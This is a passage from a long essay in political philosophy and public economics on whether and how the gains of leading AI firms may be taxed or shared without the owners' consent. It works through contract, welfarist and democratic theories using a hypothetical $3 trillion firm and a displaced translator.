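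Buchanan and Tullock also explain why people might want the state to redistribute income. An extra $1,000 matters more to people when they are poor, so anyone who can't foresee their own fortunes would benefit from giving up some money in good years and receiving some in bad ones. Private insurers can't easily sell this cover, because few people can afford it at the start of their lives and those who have it can work less and claim more. People might therefore agree to a compulsory scheme. *Pareto Optimality, External Costs, and Income Redistribution* compares this with two hunters who agree how to divide the catch before they set out. If they wait until afterwards, the one who caught more will put it down to skill and refuse to share. Founders of successful AI firms may well react the same way.

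This view still limits what a majority may take. Buchanan and Tullock expected majorities to redistribute more than people would have chosen in advance, and not necessarily to the poor. They also thought people would insist on something close to unanimity before the state could change settled property rights, as protection against confiscation. Buchanan later argued that everyone might agree to a progressive income tax if they knew about it before they earned the income, but not to a tax on wealth they had built up under earlier rules. His theory therefore gives much better support to a tax on future AI gains than to a one-time levy on firms that have already succeeded.

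It is rather late for such an agreement about AI, because most people already know whether they own shares in a leading firm. Buchanan proposed leaving a gap between approving a rule and applying it, so that people find it harder to predict how it will affect them. Today's investors would probably accept a tax on extreme profits more readily if it began in 2046 rather than next January.

AI also makes it less safe to assume that people will win some votes and lose others. If AI settles who is rich for generations, a person who loses the decisive vote may have no later chance to make up for it. Owners would then have more reason to demand protection against confiscation, and everyone else to demand a guaranteed income.

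### Ten firms that insure one another

AI firms could also make an actual agreement of this kind among themselves. Suppose ten firms are competing, each with a 10% chance of winning, and exactly one will win and be worth $3 trillion. Before anyone knows which, they agree that the winner will put half its value into a pool and that all ten will share the pool equally. The winner pays in $1.5 trillion, gets $150 billion back and ends up with $1.65 trillion. Each loser gets $150 billion instead of nothing.

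A firm's average payoff is $300 billion with or without the pool, so risk-neutral investors like those in the example firm would be indifferent, while owners who dislike risk would gain. A founder who owns 1% of one of the firms and nothing else has a 10% chance of $30 billion. If the value of money to her rises with its square root, a common way to model dislike of risk, that chance is worth the same to her as a guaranteed $300 million. With the pool, her prospects are worth about $2.3 billion. She could sign for selfish reasons alone, and if her firm won, she would have little reason to complain about having to pay.

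The pool weakens each firm's incentive to succeed, because it halves the difference between winning and losing. Raising a firm's chance of success by one percentage point is worth $15 billion on average with the pool, compared with $30 billion without it. Competition authorities might also object to rivals sharing their profits. And a fund that holds equal stakes in all ten firms gains nothing from the pool, because it already receives the same amount whichever firm wins.

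The translator gets nothing from the pool either, because she has no share in any of the firms. If the firms admitted the public as an eleventh member, each would lose about $14 billion on average, and the public would bring no chance of winning in return, so a selfish shareholder would refuse. Mutual insurance justifies sharing among people who each had a chance of winning. It covers the translator only if people make the agreement before they know who will own shares, or if she has something the owners need.

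### Why owners might need everyone else's support

The British economist Robert Sugden, who follows Buchanan, thinks the owners need other people's continued support for the market. Sugden (2023), in *Relational equality, mutual benefit and social insurance*, imagines a poor island where people farm, fish and make a few goods by hand, and have roughly equal opportunities. Traders arrive from a large, rich economy, and the islanders must decide together whether to trade with them. Most would gain, but some craftsmen would lose their living, and nobody can be sure who will lose in the long run. A cautious islander would want insurance. One who was confident of gaining would want the others to keep supporting trade, which they are more likely to do if they can expect a growing share of the benefits. All of them therefore have reason to accept a compulsory, tax-funded scheme that gives everyone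 the opportunity to share in the new wealth.

The argument works much the same way if AI arrives instead of traders. It also gives the rich a reason to contribute, because their talents and assets would be worth very little without a large economy. A $3 trillion firm, for example, would be worth almost nothing without customers.

Sugden (2019), in *The community of advantage*, holds that each person must be able to expect to benefit relative to a baseline that changes over time and that no abstract principle of fairness can justify. This deals with the baseline problem in practice without solving it. He does not claim that the market gives people what they deserve. Insurance against bad luck must also be partial, because full compensation would remove the rewards that lead people to find out what others want.

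Sugden's argument supports a narrower kind of sharing than many AI proposals do. He thinks a London lawyer owes support to a McDonald's worker in Middlesbrough, who belongs to the same national insurance scheme, but not to a waiter who serves the lawyer on holiday in Thailand. By the same reasoning, American AI owners would owe support to displaced Americans but not to displaced Kenyans. Sugden also rejects an unconditional basic income because he expects people who can work to be willing to do so. As long as suitable jobs exist, his argument therefore supports helping displaced workers more strongly than paying everyone a dividend.

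How much the owners need the public's support is partly an empirical question. If they no longer needed other people as workers or customers, and could ignore their votes, they would lose this selfish reason to share just when others most needed the money. Sugden is also inconsistent about who must benefit. In 2019 he wrote that each individual must be able to expect a share, but in 2023 he wrote that "most people" must benefit in the long run. The earlier version would cover a translator in the losing minority, but the later one might not.

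### Agreements that nobody made

No real population has made the agreement that Buchanan and Tullock describe, and Sugden's islanders are imaginary. At most, these arguments show that people would have agreed, and Dworkin argues that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because you didn't know it was valuable, and on Tuesday you learn what it is worth. A buyer can't demand it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that you would have said yes on Monday. An AI founder could make a similar complaint. Before her firm succeeded, she might gladly have promised half her shares for insurance against failure. But nobody offered her that insurance, so she took the whole risk herself, and now the state wants her to pay the premium.

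The objection is especially damaging to defenses of the Kaldor-Hicks test that appeal to consent. Some legal scholars argue that people would agree in advance to whatever rules create the most wealth, because they would gain on average. But a translator who permanently loses her career does not receive the average gain. In *Hypothetical consent and moral force*, Brudney (1991) concludes that law-and-economics writers' appeals to hypothetical consent have no moral force.

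Cynthia Stark defends theories based on hypothetical consent in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000). Critics answer that if the imagined agreement serves only to test a rule's fairness, the reasons for accepting the rule are what justify it, and the agreement adds nothing. But the test is still demanding, because everyone, including whoever does worst under the rule, must have a good enough reason to accept it. This rules out leaving the workers 40 worse off simply because the owners gained 100.

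Hypothetical consent sometimes matters in its own right. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would have agreed, but not on a conscious one who refuses, even if she would have agreed a week earlier. AI owners are like the conscious patient, since the state can ask them and they can refuse. Hypothetical consent can help to show that a tax treats them fairly, but the state's right to collect it must come from somewhere else, such as a constitution that already applied when they invested.

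### What everyone could accept in the example firm

Suppose that when the investors put in their $100 billion, the law already gave the public half the firm's shares if it succeeded. The owners would keep $1.5 trillion, still more than their required return. If the firm's AI cost workers $400 billion, the public's $1.5 trillion would more than cover their losses. Everyone could accept this law compared with a world in which the firm never existed. The same is true of any public share worth more than the workers' losses and less than the $1.92 trillion surplus, provided the money reaches the people who lost.

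If parliament first proposes the levy after the firm has succeeded, the owners will be $1.5 trillion worse off than they were the day before. From that baseline, they could reject even a 5% levy, worth $150 billion, unless they got something of equal value in return. Buchanan and Tullock's theory could still allow a later tax under general powers that the owners could have accepted before investing. A one-time 50% levy on a few successful companies is much harder to defend this way, because it is close to the confiscation people would have wanted protection from. But if the right baseline is the world before AI, the workers also have a veto, and owners who keep the whole $3 trillion have imposed a $400 billion loss on them without their agreement.

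## The view that consent matters only through its effects on welfare

Utilitarians judge a tax by adding up everyone's well-being under it, counting each person equally, so neither the owner of an AI firm nor the worker it replaces has a veto. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of welfarism, the broader view that only people's well-being matters when comparing outcomes. Economists call the formula that combines everyone's well-being into one total a social welfare function. For utilitarians it is a simple sum, while other welfarists give extra weight to the worst off.

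The case for sharing AI gains then rests on the declining marginal value of money, the idea that an extra dollar matters less to people the more they already have. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's income adds the same amount of well-being. If so, an extra dollar is worth 1,000 times as much to a translator on $20,000 a year as to a shareholder on $20 million. Moving $1,000 from the shareholder to the translator raises total well-being whether or not the shareholder agrees. The shareholder's resentment counts as a loss of well-being, but so does the resentment of a translator who gets nothing. Utilitarians judge legitimacy by the same standard, so they think the state should have the right to tax without consent if people's lives go better when it has that right.

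Taken alone, this reasoning leads to complete equality. *The Optimal Taxation of Height* (Mankiw and Weinzierl, 2009) recounts Francis Edgeworth's 1897 point that a utilitarian planner who knew everyone's abilities would equalise incomes after tax. William Vickrey in 1945 and James Mirrlees in 1971 pointed out that a government can see what people earn but not what they could earn, so a talented person facing a very high tax can work less and pass for someone less talented. The planner therefore has to accept some inequality to keep people working. Economists still use this approach to study taxes.

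### Reactions instead of consent

A formula for the best flat-rate income tax shows the trade-off. Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, write it as

τ = (1 − g) / (1 − g + e)

where τ is the tax rate. The letter g stands for the value of a dollar divided among people in proportion to their incomes, compared with a dollar divided equally. It is low when most income goes to people who need it least. The letter e measures how strongly people react, as the percentage by which total income rises when the share they keep rises by 1%.

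The formula has no term for whether taxpayers agree to the tax. If g is 0.5 and nobody reacts to the tax, e is zero and the best rate is 100%. The best rate falls to 67% if e is 0.25, and to 33% if e is 1.

Owners of capital can react to redistribution in more ways than most workers can. They can move their money abroad, hire better accountants, or spend their money instead of investing it. Most importantly, they can decline to invest in the first place. A utilitarian planner must therefore offer terms that investors will accept, which resembles asking for their consent. But the planner does this only because there would be no gains to share if nobody funded the firm.

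### A tax that leaves the investment worthwhile

Most taxes on investment discourage some of it, but a tax on surplus need not. The economists Korinek and Lockwood explain in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that taxing the return investors require reduces investment, while taxing any return above that does not, because they would have invested without the extra return.

The same reasoning applies to monopoly profits. Suppose an AI firm would make $100 million by charging $20 a month and $90 million by charging $25. A 50% tax on profit would leave it with $50 million or $45 million, so it would still do best to charge $20 and wouldn't gain by passing the tax on to customers.

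The example firm's investors required a success to be worth $1.08 trillion, and the firm ended up worth $3 trillion. The table shows what they would have expected if they had known the tax in advance.

| Tax on the firm's value | Owners keep on success | Average payoff | Would they invest? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $3 trillion | $300 billion | Yes |
| 50% | $1.5 trillion | $150 billion | Yes |
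| 64% | $1.08 trillion | $108 billion | Only just |
| 65% | $1.05 trillion | $105 billion | No |

At 64% the state collects the whole surplus, which is $1.92 trillion if the firm succeeds and $192 billion on average, but at 65% it collects nothing because nobody would start the firm.

The 64% applies only to a firm with these numbers. A firm with the same cost and odds, but worth $2 trillion if it succeeded, could bear a tax of only 46%. A single rate on the value of every AI company would therefore stop some worthwhile investments and leave much of the surplus from others untaxed.

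A cash-flow tax deals with this by sharing the costs as well as the gains. At a rate of 50%, the state would pay $50 billion of the example firm's $100 billion cost by letting investors deduct the full amount immediately, with a refund if they had no other income to deduct it from. It would then take half of whatever the firm became worth. Investors would put in half as much and receive half as much, so their percentage return would be the same as without the tax. Even a firm worth $1.08 trillion on success would go ahead, since its investors would get back an average of $54 billion on their $50 billion.

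The state would not need to know the odds, but it would have to pay for failures. If investors backed ten such firms and one succeeded, the state would contribute $500 billion, including $450 billion to the nine that failed. Korinek and Lockwood think it would be difficult in practice to treat gains and losses equally. Without refunds for failed firms, the tax would again discourage risky investments. A successful firm worth $1.08 trillion would owe $490 billion on its profit of $980 billion. Counting the nine failures, investors would get back an average of $59 billion for each $100 billion they put in.

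### Measuring surplus before anyone knows who will win

Any other tax on surplus requires the government to estimate the return investors needed. If the true chance of success had been 8%, they would have needed $1.35 trillion, and the highest workable tax would have been 55%. At 15%, those figures would have been $720 billion and 76%. To let investors know the rate in advance, a legislature would have to choose it while experts still disagreed about whether the technology would work.

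Setting the rate too high would do more harm than setting it too low. If the legislature chose 55% when investors would have accepted 64%, the public would miss $270 billion from a successful firm. If it chose 64% when they would have accepted only 55%, there would be no firm. Uncertainty about the odds is therefore a good reason to set the rate well below the best estimate of the maximum investors would accept.

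Governments usually tax returns above a fixed threshold, so they don't have to estimate the odds. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey, describes taxes of this kind on excess profits, windfalls and rents. A threshold set at a 20% return on the original investment might seem generous for an electricity company, but for the example firm it would count $2.88 trillion as excess, including $960 billion that investors needed to compensate them for the risk of losing everything.

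Sharing out the gains could also affect what owners do after investing. If a founder kept only one cent of each extra dollar of surplus, she would have little reason to turn a $2 trillion company into a $3 trillion one. Korinek and Lockwood accept that some high returns may be needed to encourage further innovation. They do not count those returns as surplus, even if the firm could have covered its original costs without them.

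### Taxes on consumption, capital and compute

Korinek and Lockwood use a utilitarian planner to study which taxes would work best as AI replaced labour. They consider flat taxes at constant rates, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone. They focus on cases in which AI displaces much human work, though they accept that this may not happen.

Taxes on wages would raise less relative to the size of the economy as capital's share of income grew. If people work 0.5% more when their take-home pay rises by 1%, the maximum revenue by the paper's formula is 50% of output when capital receives a third of income, and less than 10% when it receives nine-tenths.

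The paper therefore recommends relying mainly on consumption taxes while people remain the main consumers. A constant consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend. It also taxes existing wealth. Under a 100% consumption tax, a shareholder with $1 million can buy $500,000 worth of goods, as if the state had taken half the money at the start. In a model with no labour, an extremely high consumption tax brings everyone close to equal consumption without slowing investment. Real governments could not go that far, because people would evade the tax or produce more at home.

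Korinek and Lockwood set aside an explicit, one-time tax on existing wealth, partly because people could object to it as expropriation. But they acknowledge that an unexpected rise in the consumption tax is an implicit levy on the same wealth. If only welfare matters, the two taxes can differ only in how people react to them. An owner who insists on consent should presumably object to both.

Korinek and Lockwood treat compute, the processing power that AI runs on, as a form of capital. They would at first tax AI services only when consumers buy them, because taxing the chips and robots that firms use in production would discourage investment. In a later stage, AI systems produce most output and use much of it for purposes other than human consumption. A consumption tax can't reach those resources, so a tax on capital becomes the main source of revenue.

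In the model of that later stage, the planner gives no weight to the holders of capital, who may be AI systems or a few people so rich that further consumption adds almost nothing to their well-being. Even so, the best tax is only about 4% of the capital each year, because a higher tax would leave less capital to grow and be taxed later. That 4% is the rate at which people are usually thought to discount the future, and on $3 trillion it would raise $120 billion a year. With different assumptions about how people value future consumption, the best rate is about 11%. Korinek and Lockwood would tax any identifiable surplus much more heavily, at rates approaching 100%.

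Growiec and colleagues are more favourable to taxes on capital, including compute and robots. They find that if AI could do all essential work, these taxes would permanently reduce income inequality, provided the state paid out the revenue equally and let the payments grow with capital income. Giving everyone non-transferable holdings of capital would do the same and also make ownership less unequal. But a tax on tokens would lose its effect as income moved from software to hardware.

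Growiec and colleagues' model assumes that people keep saving enough for the economy to grow, and it leaves their preferences unspecified. A capital tax close to 100% therefore makes incomes nearly equal in the model without reducing investment. This shows how income would be distributed if owners didn't react to the tax, but welfarists can't choose a rate without knowing how owners would react. Growiec and colleagues also decline to say how much inequality is acceptable.

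Faivre and Cen discuss taxes meant to change what firms do. In Ohio, a utility told households to expect bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. A tax on electricity use could make AI firms pay for costs like these. The right rate would depend on the harm, not on the firm's surplus. If a firm couldn't make a profit after paying for the damage it did, a utilitarian would usually prefer that nobody invested in it. Faivre and Cen warn that such taxes are hard to design because a data centre's electricity may serve both AI and other uses, and firms may move to places with lower taxes.

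### The dispute over a global capital tax

Trammell and Patel propose a worldwide tax on capital with higher rates for larger fortunes. They concede that it would discourage saving, which would do more damage than it does today because growth would depend on accumulating capital. They still think the tax would be worthwhile for anyone who wants to limit inequality, because taxes on land and other natural resources could not do enough. Natural resources account for no more than about 5% of the world's income.

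The tax would have to be worldwide because owners can choose where to put new investment. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor puts all the proceeds into the other country, that country will have twice as much after about a decade. If capital earns 100%, this takes one year.

The economist Brian Albrecht thinks the proposal would hurt workers. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he points out that labour's share of income could fall a long way without reaching zero. It would reach zero only if machines were perfect substitutes for people or if capital could grow for ever without its return falling too low to attract savers. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet because equipment soon becomes obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers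 want a 3% net return, new machines must earn at least 33%, however many already exist.

As long as production still needs workers, a tax on capital can lower wages. Suppose savers insist on a return of 5% a year after tax. With a 50% tax on capital income, a machine must earn 10% to be worth buying, so machines that would earn between 5% and 10% don't get built. Workers then have less equipment, so they produce and earn less. An agreement between all countries would stop owners from moving their capital to avoid the tax, but they could still save less. Albrecht adds that the easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more the tax reduces the amount of capital.

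That last argument doesn't hold if machines are perfect substitutes for workers. Wages then don't depend on how much capital there is, so savers and investors bear the whole of a capital tax, according to Mayr's *Taxing Capital in the Presence of Trickle-down Effects*. Albrecht's criticism is therefore strongest for the period before full automation, which may be long. It also supports Korinek and Lockwood's advice to tax consumption first.

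In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would avoid discouraging saving in an economy that runs on capital alone. They still prefer taxing capital because a flat consumption tax would not stop a few people from eventually owning almost everything, and they worry about the power those people would have. A welfarist can share that worry if concentrated power is likely to make people's lives worse.

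Albrecht's argument about wages applies to the return that savers require. If the state could identify the example firm's surplus, taxing it would not drive investors away.

### The tax on height

Many people object to utilitarian taxation because it would permit taxes that seem unfair. Mankiw and Weinzierl illustrate this objection with a tax on height. Tall people earn more on average, and nobody can become shorter to avoid a tax. Height is therefore a clue to earning ability that people can't hide by working less. In a sample of 1,738 white American men in their thirties, those over six feet earned $17.28 an hour on average, while those under five feet ten earned $14.84. From these figures, Mankiw and Weinzierl calculate that under a utilitarian tax, a tall man earning $50,000 would pay $4,500 more than a short man with the same income.

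"The Optimal Taxation of Height" argues that we must either accept a tax on height or admit that the standard theory of taxation leaves out something important about justice. A utilitarian could reply that a height tax would reduce welfare by humiliating people or weakening their trust in the tax system. But this seems to miss why most people object, which is that they think it unfair to tax a man more for being tall, even if he doesn't much mind.

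If mathematics scores at sixteen predicted who would found a successful AI company, the same reasoning would support an extra tax on people with high scores, including those who became schoolteachers.

The height tax example gives less support to the view that owners must consent. Tall people have not individually agreed to ordinary income tax either, yet few of those who reject the height tax think income tax is illegitimate. They object that the state would treat people with equal incomes differently for no good reason. Their objection suggests that something besides welfare matters, but not that it is consent.

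### Letting fairness into the calculation

Saez and Stantcheva change the theory to allow for such judgments. They give each person a welfare weight, which represents how much society values an extra dollar for that person. A small change in taxes is an improvement if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses. In standard utilitarian theory, the weights depend only on how much a dollar adds to someone's well-being. Here they can also depend on facts that society considers relevant to fairness, such as whether someone comes from a disadvantaged background or how much tax they already pay.

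Suppose that taking a dollar from an AI shareholder gives a translator only 80 cents, because the tax discourages some investment. If a dollar has a weight of 1 for the translator and 0.2 for the shareholder, the weighted gain is 0.8 and the weighted loss is 0.2, so the tax is worthwhile. If society thinks the shareholder earned the money and sets the shareholder's weight at 0.9, the loss exceeds the gain and the tax should not go ahead.

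The weights can also rule out most taxes like the height tax. Saez and Stantcheva suggest that the state should treat people with equal incomes differently only if doing so benefits the group it treats worse. A height tax that left tall people poorer would fail this test.

A society could similarly give more weight to a dollar taken from an unwilling owner than to one given freely. If the extra weight were moderate, a great enough need could outweigh the lack of consent, but an extremely high weight would come close to Nozick's veto.

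Saez and Stantcheva take society's judgments as given, so their method can't be used to show that those judgments are right. If most people thought it fair to take everything from founders they disliked, the method could be used to support that too. The method also compares only small changes, but a series of them can lead from any tax system to a very different one. Sher (2021) argues that the rankings this implies contradict one another whenever the weights depart from the utilitarian pattern.

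### What welfare permits in the example firm

A utilitarian who knew the example firm's numbers would announce a tax of nearly 64% before anyone invested. If the firm succeeded, the owners would keep about $1.08 trillion and the public would receive about $1.92 trillion. Since nobody knows the numbers that precisely, the rate should be lower, or the state should share the cost of failures through a cash-flow tax. A gift of 5% of the shares, worth $150 billion, is not better merely because it is voluntary, although it may provoke less avoidance than a tax of the same size.

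Because an extra dollar does more for people who have little, a utilitarian would send much of the revenue to the poorest countries, if it could reach people there, rather than keep it all in the firm's own country. Divided equally, the $1.92 trillion would come to about $5,600 for each American or about $230 for each person in the world.

Once the firm has succeeded, the required return no longer has a special status. The investors have already put in their $100 billion, and even a levy on the whole $3 trillion could not undo that investment. A utilitarian would let the owners keep a large share only to encourage them to keep running the firm well and to avoid deterring future investors.

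## The view that property comes with tax rules a democracy may set

Once the firm has succeeded, a utilitarian would let the owners keep their $3 trillion only if doing so had better consequences than taking it. Many philosophers want to give owners firmer rights than that, but not a veto. They hold that owners have a real right to their property, but that the law, including tax law, determines what their property includes. If just laws give the public half of an AI firm's gains, the owners have a right to the other half, but they can't refuse to hand over the public's half because it never belonged to them.

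### Why pre-tax income is not a baseline

Two philosophers at New York University, Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel, made the best-known case for this view in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002). They argue that most people are wrong to think of their pre-tax income as their own money, some of which the state then takes.

Murphy and Nagel argue that markets need law. Without courts, police and a system of property rights, the example firm couldn't sell shares, enforce its contracts or keep strangers out of its data centres. Law needs taxes to pay the judges and the police, so the owners couldn't have had their $3 trillion without taxes. That pre-tax figure is part of a calculation that depends on the whole legal system, not a sum they held before the state existed. Murphy and Nagel conclude that we can't judge a tax by how much of that figure it takes, and that we have to compare whole systems of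 property and tax and ask which is more just.

Patents show how arbitrary the pre-tax figure can be. Suppose the firm is worth $3 trillion with twenty-year patents and would be worth $2 trillion with ten-year ones. A legislature could leave the owners with $2 trillion either by granting ten-year patents or by granting twenty-year patents and taxing away a third of the firm's value. Few people would say that the shorter patents rob the owners of $1 trillion, and on Murphy and Nagel's view the tax doesn't rob them either.

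In an example from The Political Quarterly, a market trader pays 10% of the day's takings to the council. He may feel that without the fee he could have packed up a couple of hours early and been just as well off. But the fee pays for the council facilities that made his sales possible. Huemer would still object that a tax to pay for the courts doesn't justify one to pay for a dividend.

A better answer to the owners is that property also restricts people who don't own it. If a laid-off translator walks into the firm's data centre and starts using its computers, the police will remove her. She never agreed to the laws that let them do so. Anyone who thinks a tax needs the owners' consent has to explain why enforcing their property rights doesn't need hers. Nozick would reply that the owners' rights exist independently of the law, but Murphy and Nagel deny this. They think the state must be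 able to justify the whole system to her as well as to the owners, and a share of the gains may be part of that justification.

This argument does not settle what the tax rate should be. Murphy accepts in a later article, *Taxes, Property, Justice* (2005), that it leaves open a full range of views from left to right, depending on how much weight people give to values such as liberty, welfare and personal responsibility. A libertarian could accept every step and still favour a 10% tax, but she would have to show that a low-tax system is better for liberty rather than start from the claim that a higher tax takes what is hers.

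### What owners may expect from the rules

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) had already explained what sort of right owners have if the law defines their property. His theory concerns the basic structure of society, which is its main institutions taken together, including the constitution, markets and the laws of property and tax. He asked which principles free and rational people would accept for this structure if they were equals and did not know their own place in society. He thought they would first secure equal basic liberties, and then allow economic inequalities only if everyone had a fair chance at the best positions and the worst-off group did as well as possible.

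These principles apply to the structure, not to each purchase or investment made within it. A customer who buys an AI subscription doesn't have to ask how it will affect the distribution of wealth. But many deals that are each fair can, over the years, lead to a situation in which later deals are unfair. If one firm ended up employing most of the remaining translators, they would have to take the wage it offered or leave the trade, even though nobody had cheated anyone. No single customer could have foreseen or prevented this. Rawls therefore relied on the background rules, including taxes, to keep the system fair.

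If a society's basic structure is just, people are entitled to what its rules assign them for what they have done. Rawls called these entitlements legitimate expectations and distinguished them from moral desert. People may say that a football team that lost a final through bad luck deserved to win, but the other team is entitled to the trophy. Similarly, a founder whose AI firm succeeds may be no more talented or hard-working than others who failed, but she is entitled to her gains because the rules assigned them to whoever succeeded.

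On this view she, like Chamberlain, has no claim to a share that the law has already set aside as tax. But the same law also limits what the government can take from her. If the law taxes the example firm at 30% of its value, an official who tried to collect 50% would be taking $600 billion that belongs to the owners.

A legitimate expectation doesn't guarantee that the rules will stay as they are. Persad (2017), in *Downward mobility and Rawlsian justice*, argues that a Rawlsian society would be right to give people no special protection against a fall in their economic position. On this view, a translator whose wages collapse has the same claim to opportunities and support as anyone else, but no claim to her old salary. A shareholder would have no right to have next year's dividends taxed at this year's rate. A retroactive tax on investments people have already made is harder to defend.

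A further difficulty arises if the rules were unjust to begin with. An American slaveholder in 1850 expected the law to keep protecting what it counted as his property, and almost nobody today thinks this gave him a moral claim to it. Current tax law isn't comparable with slavery, but few followers of Rawls think it fully just. If an investor says she planned in good faith around a low tax on capital gains, Rawlsians can answer that the rate should never have been so low. Rawls's theory mostly describes a just society, so it doesn't specify exactly how much her plans should count in an unjust one.

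### What takes the place of consent

Even a just tax needs somebody with the right to impose it. Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* that governments had almost never got that right from their subjects' consent, and that nearly all of them had begun in conquest or usurpation. Even in England's Revolution of 1688, "the majority of seven hundred" decided who would rule nearly ten million people. He reckoned that no law in Athens, the most extensive democracy he knew of in history, had ever received the votes of a tenth of the people who had to obey it.

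Hume also thought that consent wouldn't explain much even if people had given it. If everyone had promised to obey the government, one could still ask why people should keep their promises. He answered that trade and cooperation would be impossible otherwise. But society would be just as impossible without laws and magistrates, so the need for government is a direct reason to obey it, and the promise adds nothing. He also rejected as absurd Locke's claim that the state can't tax people without their own consent or that of their representatives, which he said conflicted with the practice of every country but Britain.

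This takes away the AI owners' veto, but Hume was wary of confiscation. He based the duty to respect property on the same social need as the duty to obey government. He believed that all land and houses had passed through fraud or injustice at some point, but that the needs of society ruled out an inquiry into it. He also expected more harm than good from "violent innovations", even by a legislature. The main weakness of his argument is that it supports any government that keeps order, including a usurper's once it has lasted long enough. It gives no reason to think an elected parliament has a better right to tax an AI firm than a competent dictator.

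Later theories give democracy a larger role. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, Rawls turned in *Political Liberalism* (1993) to societies whose citizens permanently disagree about religion and philosophy. He argued that governments use power legitimately when they follow a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably be expected to accept. As in Buchanan's theory, an AI owner may have good reason to accept the constitution even if she thinks a particular levy is foolish.

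The American philosopher Thomas Christiano goes further and explains why losing a vote can create a duty. His *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011) starts from the principle that a society should advance everyone's interests equally. People disagree about what this requires, for instance whether founders should keep 90% or 40% of their gains, and their judgments tend to favour their own interests. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Constitution of Equality*, the theory therefore requires institutions that treat people as equals in a way ordinary people can see. Christiano calls this public equality. An equal vote provides it, because even people who think the result is unjust can see that their opinion counted for as much as anyone else's.

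Suppose Congress passes a 50% levy and an owner refuses to pay because she thinks it unjust. The translator who voted for the levy is equally sure that it is just. If the owner could block it, her judgment would count for more than the translator's and everyone else's. On Christiano's theory, she therefore ought to pay even if she is right that the levy is unjust.

### What a majority may not do

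Christiano thinks a vote loses its authority when it clearly denies the equality its authority rests on. A majority may not violate the core of people's rights to vote, or their freedoms of conscience, expression, association and privacy. People must also have a minimum of economic resources. These limits don't include a right to keep a very large fortune, but they would prevent a legislature from taxing a founder for criticising the president or taking away her vote because she is rich. The legislature also couldn't let people whom AI had put out of work become destitute without damaging its claim to their obedience.

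To show that these limits are strict, Christiano imagines a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If every democratic decision had some moral weight, the wishes of millions of voters should outweigh such a small harm, but almost nobody thinks they do. He concludes that the decision has no weight, just as one might think that a sadist's pleasure has no value even though pleasure normally does. He allows courts to strike down such laws if experience shows that they can do so reliably without also blocking laws within the limits.

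Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, examines whether democracy has any authority of its own if bad results can stop a vote from being binding. If they can, perhaps only the results matter. Christiano replies that even a seriously unjust decision is binding unless it publicly treats some people as inferiors. On this view, a tax on AI gains would normally be binding even if it were much too high or much too low.

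Persistent minorities are an exception. If a distinct group almost never gets its way in any vote, its members can vote but have no real influence, and Christiano thinks they need some autonomy or a strong right to be consulted. AI owners are few, but they aren't such a minority if they can hire lobbyists, pay for campaigns and often get the laws they want. Their wealth may instead threaten everyone else's equal say, and a vote against a levy would have less authority if the owners had in effect bought it.

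Most defenders of democratic taxation also want taxes to follow general rules. A 50% tax on all returns above a stated level is a general rule, even if only three companies currently earn that much, while a tax on companies whose founders backed the losing candidate is a punishment. A levy on the largest AI companies falls between the two, and the legislature should be able to explain why it treats them differently from equally profitable oil or drug companies. Cowen (2023) argues in *Neoliberal Social Justice and Taxation* that the way states tax often matters more than the resulting distribution.

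Murphy and Nagel have some trouble explaining this limit. "Taxes, Property, Justice" rejects the traditional rule that people with equal pre-tax incomes should pay equal tax, because the rule treats pre-tax income as morally significant. So they can't object to a levy on a disliked founder simply because a popular founder with the same income pays less. They can object that the state has no good reason to treat the two differently, which is probably what most people find wrong with the levy.

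### If property is only a convention, can the state take anything?

Libertarians reply that if the owners have only what the law gives them, a legislature could presumably rewrite the law and take their homes as well as their shares.

Murphy and Nagel don't go that far, since they accept that people don't own one another and have some sympathy with the idea that people need private property to express their personalities. A critic in the Mises Review thinks this "gives away the game", because if individual rights require some private property, the state can't be free to tax it away. *Taxation and the Moral Authority of Conventions* makes a similar point more sympathetically. The moral reasons for having property conventions also set standards for what owners should be able to keep, and an excessive tax would breach those standards.

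I think the critics are right that there must be such a limit, but it doesn't help the AI owners much.

People need property to live independently and make plans. That is a reason to protect a home, savings and the tools of a trade, and to let investors earn the return they needed to invest. It is much harder to see why anyone's independence or personality requires a share of a $1.92 trillion surplus.

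Huemer's example of the hermit suggests that some property doesn't depend on the state, though a hut is far simpler than a share in a $3 trillion company. *On The Right to Private Property and Entitlement to One's Income* argues that Murphy and Nagel don't need to deny natural property rights. Even if people have a right to the fruits of their labour, nobody can say what those fruits are without rules for fair bargaining and pricing. An AI engineer's salary, for example, depends on whether the law lets her leave for a competitor.

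### People who never agreed to be governed

The American philosopher A. John Simmons argues in *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999) that a state may be good without having a right to rule. He distinguishes justifying a kind of state, which means showing that it is morally acceptable and better than having no state, from showing that a particular state is legitimate. Legitimacy is a right to impose duties on particular people, and Simmons, following Locke, thinks it depends on whether those people freely agreed. Similarly, an accountant who does a stranger's books unasked can't bill for the work, however much money it saved.

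A state can therefore be legitimate for some of its subjects and not for others. A founder who became an American by swearing an oath has arguably agreed to obey American law, while her co-founder, who was born in Ohio, may never have done so. On this view, she might have a duty to pay a levy on AI gains, but he might not. Widespread support for the levy wouldn't change this. Simmons rejects the idea, common among social scientists, that a government is legitimate if people believe it is, because a government could then make itself legitimate by indoctrinating them.

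Christiano's theory offers the reply that, although the accountant could have left the stranger alone, people who share a society unavoidably affect one another. The firm's product affects the translator's living whether or not she agrees, so they need a common rule about what each owes the other. If changing that rule required everyone's consent, one person could keep the existing rule in force against the wishes of all the rest, whereas an equal vote at least gives nobody that power.

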